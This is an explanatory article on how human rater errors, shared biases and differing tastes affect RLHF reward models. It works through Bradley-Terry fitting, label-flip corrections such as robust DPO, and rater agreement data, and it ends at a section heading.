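# Human rater error in RLHF preference data and the assumption of unbiased labels

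## How comparisons become a reward, and what it means for labels to be unbiased

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tact. People, usually called raters or annotators, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A statistical model converts their choices into a numerical reward, and further training makes high-reward answers more likely. Raters make mistakes, and the standard statistical treatment rests on the assumption that these cancel out over many choices.

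*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the usual procedure into three stages. Developers first take a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then collect preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater thought better, and use them to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model, but makes the same assumptions about how people choose.

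In 2026, human comparisons are one of several training signals, along with AI-generated preference labels and automatic checks in areas such as mathematics, where a program can test an answer. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, nobody outside the developers knows the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

### The comparison model

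Fix a prompt and write $r(A)$ for the reward of answer A. The model that nearly all of this work shares is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = F\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

The link function $F$ turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that one beats the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) requires $F$ to be increasing, to take values between 0 and 1, and to satisfy $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$. Because $F$ is increasing, a larger lead in reward gives a larger chance of winning. The symmetry condition makes the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1, so two answers with equal rewards each win half the time.

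In the Bradley-Terry model, $F$ is the logistic curve, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so the odds that A beats B are $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. A reward lead of 0.5 gives the better answer a 62% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The other common choice, the normal curve, is older. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each look at an object, such as a specimen of handwriting, produces an impression of its excellence that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. In his simplest version, Case V, the impressions vary independently and follow normal curves of equal spread. The difference between two impressions then also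 follows a normal curve, and $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution when excellence is measured in units of that difference's standard deviation.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the logistic version, in 1929, for chess tournaments. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952. Bradley became interested through taste tests, where people find it easier to compare two samples than to score many. He reports that the logistic and normal models give very similar results in applications, and compares choosing between them to choosing between logit and probit regression. They differ mainly in the tails. If one stretches the normal curve to match the logistic near the middle, a lead of 5 leaves the worse item with about a 0.7% chance of being preferred under the logistic curve and 0.2% under the normal one, so a single surprising label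 has more influence on the normal model.

RLHF adopted the logistic version with little discussion. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that the founding papers of 2017 to 2022 did not state the assumptions about raters needed to treat answers like players in a tournament.

To fit the rewards, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per label. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

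$$L(r) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}_i) - r(\text{loser}_i)\big).$$

The loss on a label is 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if this number is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, the procedure reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

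The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the probabilities or the loss, so the labels determine the rewards only up to an additive constant. If all comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own. The unknown constant does not matter in the last stage of training, because adding it to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change which of them the language model should favour. The size of the difference between two rewards does have a meaning, because the link function relates it to how often raters choose one answer over the other.

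### Four assumptions behind one word

Preference labels are unbiased if their long-run frequencies equal the choice probabilities implied by the true reward, even if individual labels vary. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "unbiased", which means free of prejudice. The claim that rater error averages out combines this condition with three others, and each can fail while the rest hold.

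Unbiased labels require one true reward, a single number for each answer around which everybody's judgments scatter. Halpern and colleagues observe that this assumption makes raters interchangeable, so conflicting preferences count as noise around a common truth. The assumption fails when groups of raters have different rewards. It also fails when preferences are circular, with most people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

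The link function must also be right. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which proposes a training method that needs no known link function, warns that performance can suffer considerably when human preferences do not exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model. When only two answers are compared, the damage is limited, because any increasing link function scores the more popular answer higher and only the size of the gap is wrong. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can be used to choose the best answer if it ranks the answers correctly, even if the distances between them are wrong.

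Rater bias most directly breaks the condition on frequencies. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each rater sees the true value of an answer plus a personal error, and chooses the answer with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry probabilities follow if the difference between a rater's two errors has the standard logistic distribution, which is centred at zero, for every prompt and every pair. Sun and colleagues call the personal error a bias, but in their model it is harmless because one rater's fondness for long answers offsets another's impatience with them. If raters share a fondness, the centre of the distribution moves away from zero and their errors no longer offset each other.

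Thurstone thought it safe to extend his normal curve from one observer to a group unless the group was split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". Such a split would distort the curve's shape. A prejudice shared by the whole group is harder to notice because it shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

Finally, independence determines how much information a given number of labels provides. Suppose 50 raters supply 200 labels each, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05. The 10,000 labels then provide about as much information as 900 independent ones, and the true margin of error is more than three times what the standard formula gives. Dependence makes the estimates look more precise than they are, but does not by itself change the value they converge to.

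None of these conditions requires raters to agree. If one answer is better by 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 38 raters in 100 will choose the other one. Some disagreement is even necessary to estimate the gap between two answers. If A won every comparison with B, the likelihood would keep rising as the estimated gap grew, so the gap would have no finite estimate. Bradley's review treats such one-sided data as a special case for this reason.

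Evidence against the model must come from the pattern of disagreement. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the other in 7. The pooled data showed no clear preference between the diets, but a test for disagreement between the judges gave a strong result. Bradley also describes a general test of fit, which compares the model's probabilities with the raw win rate for each pair. On 372 judgments of four variants of a food product, the test gave no reason to doubt the model. In his experience, the model usually fitted consumer data well, and where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Preference datasets for language models seldom allow this test because, as Sun and colleagues note, an answer typically appears in just one comparison,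 so there is no win rate to check.

### Where the fit ends up when the assumptions fail

The loss function has a minimum whether or not its assumptions are true, so a fit to bad labels still produces a reward model. A short calculation shows which one. Take a pair on which raters choose A with long-run frequency $p$, and suppose the reward model gives A a probability $q$. The average loss per label on that pair is

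$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The term $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures how divided the raters are, and no choice of reward can change it. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Summing over pairs, with a weight $w_{AB}$ for the share of comparisons that involve A and B, gives the limit of the fit as labels accumulate:

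$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{A,B} w_{AB}\, D_{KL}\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,F(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

The fit converges to the reward whose probabilities are closest to the label frequencies, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this for the Bradley-Terry model. The true reward affects the fit only through the label frequencies $p_{AB}$, so the fit can reflect it only as accurately as the raters' choices do.

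A model is misspecified when no reward it allows reproduces the frequencies, so the smallest attainable divergence is above zero. Circular preferences are the simplest example. Suppose 70% of raters choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 70% choose C over A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. If raters instead compare A with B ten times as often as either other pair, the best fit puts A ahead of C by 0.36 and ahead of B by 0.71, although 70% of raters prefer C to A. If B and C are the pair compared ten times as often, B comes out on top. The ranking therefore depends on how often the developers collect each pair, even though the preferences are identical in all three cases.

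Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them but the closest reward was still known, then trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, the typical error of the fitted rewards relative to that closest reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. At the largest sample, the predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

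Misspecification can also come from the model being fitted. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) obtains the same weighted projection for DPO and constructs an example with unlimited, flawless labels. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single adjustable parameter, which near the starting point can only raise the first answer while lowering the second by the same amount, or the reverse. Most comparisons are between the first and third answers, so fitting them raises the first answer and lowers the second, which ends up ranked below the first despite being the best. The labels here are unbiased, but the set of rewards the model can express is too small. Larger networks ease that problem but don't correct preference frequencies that are wrong to begin with.

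### A short answer and a long one

Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5. Unbiased raters would choose the short answer 62% of the time. But suppose all the raters mistake length for thoroughness and add 0.8 to the long answer before comparing. The gap they act on is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so they choose the short answer with probability $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$. A reward model fitted to these choices estimates the gap as −0.3 and so scores the long answer higher. Later training can magnify this error.

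For $n$ independent labels with win probability $p$, the standard error of the fitted gap is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The table gives intervals for increasing $n$, each centred on the value the fit converges to.

| Labels | Fitted gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.3 | 0.20 | −0.70 to 0.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.3 | 0.06 | −0.43 to −0.17 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 | 0.02 | −0.34 to −0.26 |

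The true gap, 0.5, lies outside all three intervals. With 100 labels, a cautious analyst would say that the order is uncertain, and the short answer would come out ahead by chance about one time in twenty. With 10,000 labels, the order is still wrong but no longer looks uncertain. Bayesian methods have the same problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that, for a Bradley-Terry model that combines several scores with unknown weights, the posterior distribution concentrates on the closest model in KL divergence even when the model is misspecified.

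Random error does not favour any kind of answer, and its effect on the estimates can average out or be corrected. For instance, accidental flips shrink the fitted gap towards zero, but an analyst who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage. Systematic error favours a particular kind of answer, here the long one, and collecting more labels does not remove it.

The model is also correctly specified in this example, because a reward that puts the long answer 0.3 ahead reproduces the label frequencies exactly, so the minimum KL divergence is zero. The same holds for any number of answers if the raters' bonus depends only on the answer being judged. If each answer has a true reward $r$ and receives a bonus $b$, the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with reward $r + b$, and a test of fit like Bradley's cannot detect the bonus. Predicting held-out labels from the same raters doesn't reveal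 it either, because those labels contain the same bonus. Separating $b$ from $r$ requires information from outside the comparisons, such as pairs of answers that differ in length but that experts know to be equally good.

Real datasets do not contain 10,000 labels for one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which 130 language models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, $N$ answers typically yield $N/2$ comparisons. A reward model therefore has to average labels across different pairs, using features that many answers share. These shared features let it score answers that no rater has seen, but it learns mistakes that recur across pairs just as well. If raters overrate length on most prompts, every pair of unequal length adds evidence for a length bonus, and the reward model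 applies that bonus to new answers too.

### Uncertainty budgets

More labels do not remove systematic error, so an analyst who suspects it can instead set an uncertainty budget, which is a limit on how far the real labelling process may depart from the assumed model. A conclusion or a trained model must hold up under any departure within that limit. In the example, the budget could limit the bonus that raters add to either answer relative to the other. With a limit of 0.2, a fitted gap of −0.3 means the true gap is between −0.5 and −0.1, so the long answer still appears better. With a limit of 0.8, the range is −1.1 to 0.5, which just includes the true gap, and the analyst cannot tell from the labels which answer is better. Other budgets limit the flip rate, the fraction of labels that come from an entirely different process, or the distance between the observed data and the data that ideal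 raters would have produced. Distributionally robust optimisation builds a limit of the last type into training by fitting the model against the worst data distribution within the stated distance. The analyst must choose the limit in every version, and collecting more labels reduces sampling error but not the allowance for bias. If raters in fact add 0.8, a budget of 0.2 gives a confident wrong answer, just as the ordinary fit does.

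## Random mistakes: OpenAI's summary and instruction comparisons

Early work on RLHF allowed for rater error with a single constant. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and people working at that speed make some slips however obvious the right choice is. The Bradley-Terry model has no room for such slips, because its chance of an error falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the model to

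$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + 0.05.$$

Half of the random answers match the choice the rater would have made, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability that a clip wins can't exceed 95%, and no single label can strongly affect the fit. If the reward model puts one clip 8 points ahead and the rater chooses the other, the ordinary loss is 8, while the adjusted loss is 3.

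The Atari games also gave a rough idea of how much human error hurts training, because a program could compute flawless labels from the game score. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of computed labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer computed labels. Christiano and colleagues name human error as one possible cause of the shortfall, alongside inconsistency between contractors and their uneven pace of work.

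### What agreement between raters implies

Text has no game score to check raters against, so researchers who moved on to language models compared their raters' judgments with each other or with the researchers' own. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with hired raters on only 46% of summary judgments. This figure is not comparable with later ones because the raters were choosing among more than two texts. The disagreement was still a real problem, since the raters thought highly of the resulting summaries and the researchers did not.

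In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used their own judgment as the standard for a good summary of a Reddit post and trained raters to match it. They gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest performers. On pairs of summaries from one of their models, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

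*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, for its first assistant, Anthropic spot-checked crowdworkers' writing instead of their labels because it guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. Anthropic later found that the crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, relied on about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Members of a second group, who had taken no test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

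A short calculation turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each of two raters misses it with probability $m$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-m)^2 + m^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\sqrt{2a-1}\big).$$

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate |
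|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, one model's output | Raters with researchers | 77% | 13% |
| OpenAI summaries, one model's output | Researchers with each other | 73% | 16% |
| OpenAI summaries, training data | Raters with each other | 72% | 17% |
| Anthropic assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 25% |
| InstructGPT, screened raters | Raters with each other | 73% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, unscreened raters | Raters with each other | 77% | 13% |

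The summarisation data allow a partial test of this reasoning. If three raters each err 17% of the time independently, their majority is wrong about 7.5% of the time and should agree with an equally fallible researcher on 78% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from errors that averaging reduces. A majority vote would not have raised agreement if the disagreement had come only from pairs on which every rater was guessing at random. The project still usually collected one label per comparison, because labelling more comparisons seemed a better use of raters' time than labelling each one repeatedly. Keeping low-confidence labels worked better than dropping them, and removing the raters with poorer agreement brought no improvement.

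Such a test cannot detect a bias that raters share. For example, raters might agree 73% of the time and err 16% of the time. If they instead all chose the worse answer on a fifth of the pairs because it was longer, agreement would rise to 78%, since they would never disagree on those pairs, but their error rate would double to 33%. Even without a shared bias, the equation for $m$ has a second solution, because raters who are wrong 84% of the time also agree with each other 73% of the time. Ruling that case out requires outside knowledge of the right answers. Training raters to match researchers moves their errors towards the researchers' own, which is an improvement only to the extent that the researchers are right.

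Agreement also depends on the answers being compared. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Sun and colleagues calculate the effect, assuming that rewards are normally distributed and raters' choices follow a logistic curve. The same raters label 67% of pairs correctly when the variance of the rewards, measured against the raters' noise, is 1, and 84% when it is 10. Higher agreement may therefore mean better raters or just more varied answers, so the table doesn't establish that InstructGPT's screening test made its raters worse.

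For the same reason, an implied error rate of 16% is different from a flip rate, which counts only reversals beyond the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model already predicts. A dataset with a flip rate of zero can still have 73% agreement.

InstructGPT's raters also ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields up to 36 strongly correlated comparisons per ranking. When OpenAI shuffled these into the training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so the developers grouped all comparisons for a prompt together. The overfitting would have occurred even with perfectly careful raters, because it came from treating correlated comparisons as independent.

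### What symmetric flips do to the reward

Let $p$ be the probability that a rater following the assumed model chooses A over B. Suppose that, with probability $\varepsilon$, the recorded label is the reverse of that choice, whatever the two answers are. A wins on paper either because the rater chose A and no flip occurred, or because the rater chose B and a flip did:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = p + \varepsilon(1-2p).$$

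Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$, so flips shrink every win rate's distance from one half by the same factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a true win rate of 0.90 becomes 0.82, and the log-odds, which are the fitted reward gap for that pair, fall from 2.20 to 1.52. A still wins, as it does for any flip rate below one half. At one half, every pair looks even, and above one half the winner and loser swap.

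The factor is the same for every win rate but not for every reward gap:

| True gap | True win rate | Recorded win rate at a 10% flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 2.14 |

Small gaps shrink by a fifth and large ones by more than half. No recorded gap can exceed 2.20, because even an answer that raters always prefer would lose 10% of its recorded comparisons. The recorded gaps are therefore no longer additive. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the recorded win rates imply a gap of 1.42 for each of these pairs but only 2.05 between A and C. No reward function can match all three gaps, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the flipped labels is misspecified, even though the raters' choices before flipping follow it exactly. The flipped labels follow a comparison model with a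 different link function, $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(t)$, which Christiano and colleagues used with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

Symmetric flips don't change the reward model's ranking of many answers if developers compare every pair equally often and collect enough labels. At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. If every pair receives the same number of comparisons, the answer with more wins gets the higher reward. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof of this result and warns that it may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Symmetric flips pull every answer's average win rate towards one half by the same factor, so they don't change the order of win rates.

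Random flips may change the ranking when comparisons are unbalanced. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 0, 2.2, 4.4 and 5, and developers compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and the fourth only with the first. At a 10% flip rate, the two gaps of 2.2 shrink to 1.52 each, which puts the third answer at 3.04, while the gap of 5 shrinks to 2.14. The best answer now ranks second, below one whose true reward is 0.6 lower, and collecting more labels on the same pairs will not correct the order.

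*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that as the number of items grows, smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model are enough to make its ranking conflict with the ranking by win rate. When some pairs are never compared, as is the case for most pairs in RLHF data, the two rankings can differ even if the model is exactly right.

### Correcting the loss

A known flip rate allows two corrections: a change of link function, as in 2017, or a change of loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took the second route. Write $\ell(A \succ B) = -\log\sigma(h)$ for the ordinary loss on a label in favour of A, where $h$ is A's lead over B in the rewards under training. (In DPO, these rewards come from how far training has raised or lowered the language model's probability of each answer.) When the recorded winner is A, their corrected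 loss is

$$\hat\ell(A \succ B) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, weighted by the chance that the label is correct. The second subtracts the loss for the opposite label, weighted by the chance that the label was flipped. Dividing by the denominator restores the scale. After this division, the weights for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are 1.125 and −0.125.

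The correction works on average, but not for each individual label. Suppose the rater chose A. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the record is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B \succ A)$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the record is reversed, which swaps A and B in that expression. When the two cases are averaged by probability, the $\ell(B \succ A)$ terms cancel, leaving $\left[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\right]\ell(A \succ B) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(A \succ B)$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives exactly the ordinary loss on the rater's real choice.

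For example, if the model scores A 2 points above B, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.38. When 10% of labels are flipped, the corrected losses average 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

Conservative DPO, an older heuristic, adds the second term, the reversed loss, instead of subtracting it. This limits overfitting by making the model less confident, but it also acts like a second round of label flips. In the running example, where a true win rate of 0.90 is recorded as 0.82, the model would fit 0.76.

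The number of labels the correction needs grows quickly with the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for simplified language models, a bound on the estimation error that increases by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Reaching a given quality then takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as clean data would, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%. The weights also grow, reaching 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%, so training depends on a small difference between two large numbers. At 50% the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

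A wrong guess at the flip rate brings back the bias that the method is meant to remove. For a single pair with many labels, minimising the corrected loss with an assumed rate $\tilde\varepsilon$ gives a fitted win rate of $(p'-\tilde\varepsilon)/(1-2\tilde\varepsilon)$. In the running example the true flip rate is 10% and the recorded win rate 0.82:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted win rate | Fitted gap |
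|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 1.03 | No finite value |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place. Assuming too high a rate exaggerates the gap between the two answers, and past a certain point the loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it forever by widening the gap. This also happens on clean data. If a pair has a true win rate of 0.90 and no flipped labels, assuming a 10% flip rate makes the preference look unanimous. Even at the correct rate, a network that can memorise individual labels can have the same problem, because the corrected loss on a single label has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by restricting the size of the model's parameters. Their theory also assumes the flip rate is known. In practice they tune it by cross-validation,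 and they leave open how a developer would measure it, for example by auditing labels.

In their main test, they trained a small language model to write positive film reviews on 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the robust version of DPO scored 0.99 on average, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. They made the flips symmetric and independent and excluded close calls from the pairs, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

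A single flip rate doesn't show which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison its own weight, where 1 means trusting the label, 0.5 means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. They lower the weight of labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. They also prove that such methods are limited, because even an analyst who knows the true rewards, and starts with even odds that a label was flipped, will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true reward gap between the two responses. That probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3, so a surprising label is weak evidence of a mistake when the gap is small.

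When they flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a fine-tuning experiment, their model's win rate did not fall as the flip rate grew, and it beat a model trained with ordinary DPO on the clean labels. But their guarantee requires the initial fit to point in the right direction. If most raters share a bias, the correct labels will be among those that contradict the initial fit, and the method could flip them.

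### Training on noisy labels in 2026

Experiments with real preference data fit the algebra: reversed labels shrink the gaps between answers' scores more than they disturb the answers' order. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's assistant data and trained two reward models on the results. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. The average margin between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss most of the damage. The margin halved at 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula gives a halving point of 25% for small gaps, which is between the two.

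*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them replaced by random labels, 72% with three quarters replaced, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them replaced. A random label is wrong only about half the time, so replacing three quarters of the labels is equivalent to flipping about 38% of them. At that level, accuracy on the benchmark's harder chat questions was already close to chance, at 55%.

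Flips added to human labels come on top of the raters' own mistakes. For independent symmetric errors, the factors $1-2\varepsilon$ multiply, so a dataset with 16% mistakes and 30% added flips has a combined error rate of 36%. Training is this robust to added flips only when they are random. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), randomly flipping 40% of Anthropic's labels lowered DPO's accuracy from 63% to 57%, whereas flipping only 10% in a way that depended on the answers' length lowered it to 52%.

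The largest of these tests is also the closest to textbook conditions. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much a language model's answers can improve as the number of preference labels grows. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true rewards. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons and labelled every pair twice, first by always choosing the answer with the higher reward and then by drawing the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts.

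With noiseless labels, the best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow because each further step requires multiplying the data. The same curve fitted the noisy results well, though less closely. For the smallest model, it explained 95% of the variation, down from 99% without noise. Theory predicts the same form with or without noise, and that noise reduces only the guaranteed size of the gain. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

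A third of the labels in this experiment favoured the worse answer, but the flip rate, as defined here, is zero because every label was drawn independently from the Bradley-Terry model, with one true reward and the correct link function. The labels were therefore unbiased, and the study shows that a very large amount of random error is tolerable under those conditions. It provides no evidence about human raters, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

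### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues offer a general defence of the Bradley-Terry model, arguing that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which random label errors can leave intact. Instead of a logistic curve, they assume only that the chance of a correct label is at least one half and rises with the true gap in reward. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this assumption, and so do Bradley-Terry labels with symmetric flips. A model that agrees with such labels as often as possible will tend to recover the true order, whatever the shape of the curve. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer wins, without looking at its opponent, can also be used as a reward model.

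Their formal guarantee is narrower than the argument. It requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of the labels, and often with far more. If OpenAI's raters were right about 84% of the time, as their agreement suggests, even a reward model that ordered every pair correctly would agree with only about 84% of their labels.

The order of the scores is also enough for only some uses of a reward model. Picking the best of several answers depends only on order. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on the gaps between scores, because the ideal result multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a true gap of 5 should multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 148. After 10% of the labels have flipped, the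 fitted gap of 2.14 multiplies them by only 8.5. A developer can offset uniform shrinkage by weakening the penalty, but flips shrink the largest gaps most, and these separate acceptable answers from terrible ones.

The defence depends most on the assumption that raters are right at least half the time on every kind of pair. The raters who mistook length for thoroughness violate this assumption, and a reward model that perfectly reproduces their rankings will put the wrong answer first.

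## Different tastes: the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Many comparisons have no single right answer, but corrections for random rater mistakes assume that every comparison has one. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model replied in 53 words and another in 356, and raters disagreed about which reply was better. A rater who wants a quick opinion and one who wants a list of considerations can choose different replies and both be right.

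Such splits are usually not visible in public preference datasets, because the developers either collected one label per pair or published only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two datasets and studied where raters disagreed. The necklace question comes from MultiPref, which the Allen Institute for AI hosts. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, comes from Nvidia, which left pairs with high disagreement out of its original release. Most prompts in both are real users' requests to chatbots.

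| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| What each rater recorded | The better answer, and whether it was slightly or significantly better, or a tie | A helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

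A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a difference of two or more points between a rater's scores for the two answers counts as a significant preference. Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so two raters with strong opposite preferences lower it far more than two who differ only in the strength of their preference.

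These figures alone are consistent with random mistakes. If every pair had a right answer, the agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters would imply that each rater missed it 16% of the time. With four such raters, at least one would dissent on half of all pairs. The case for different tastes therefore depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Ten causes

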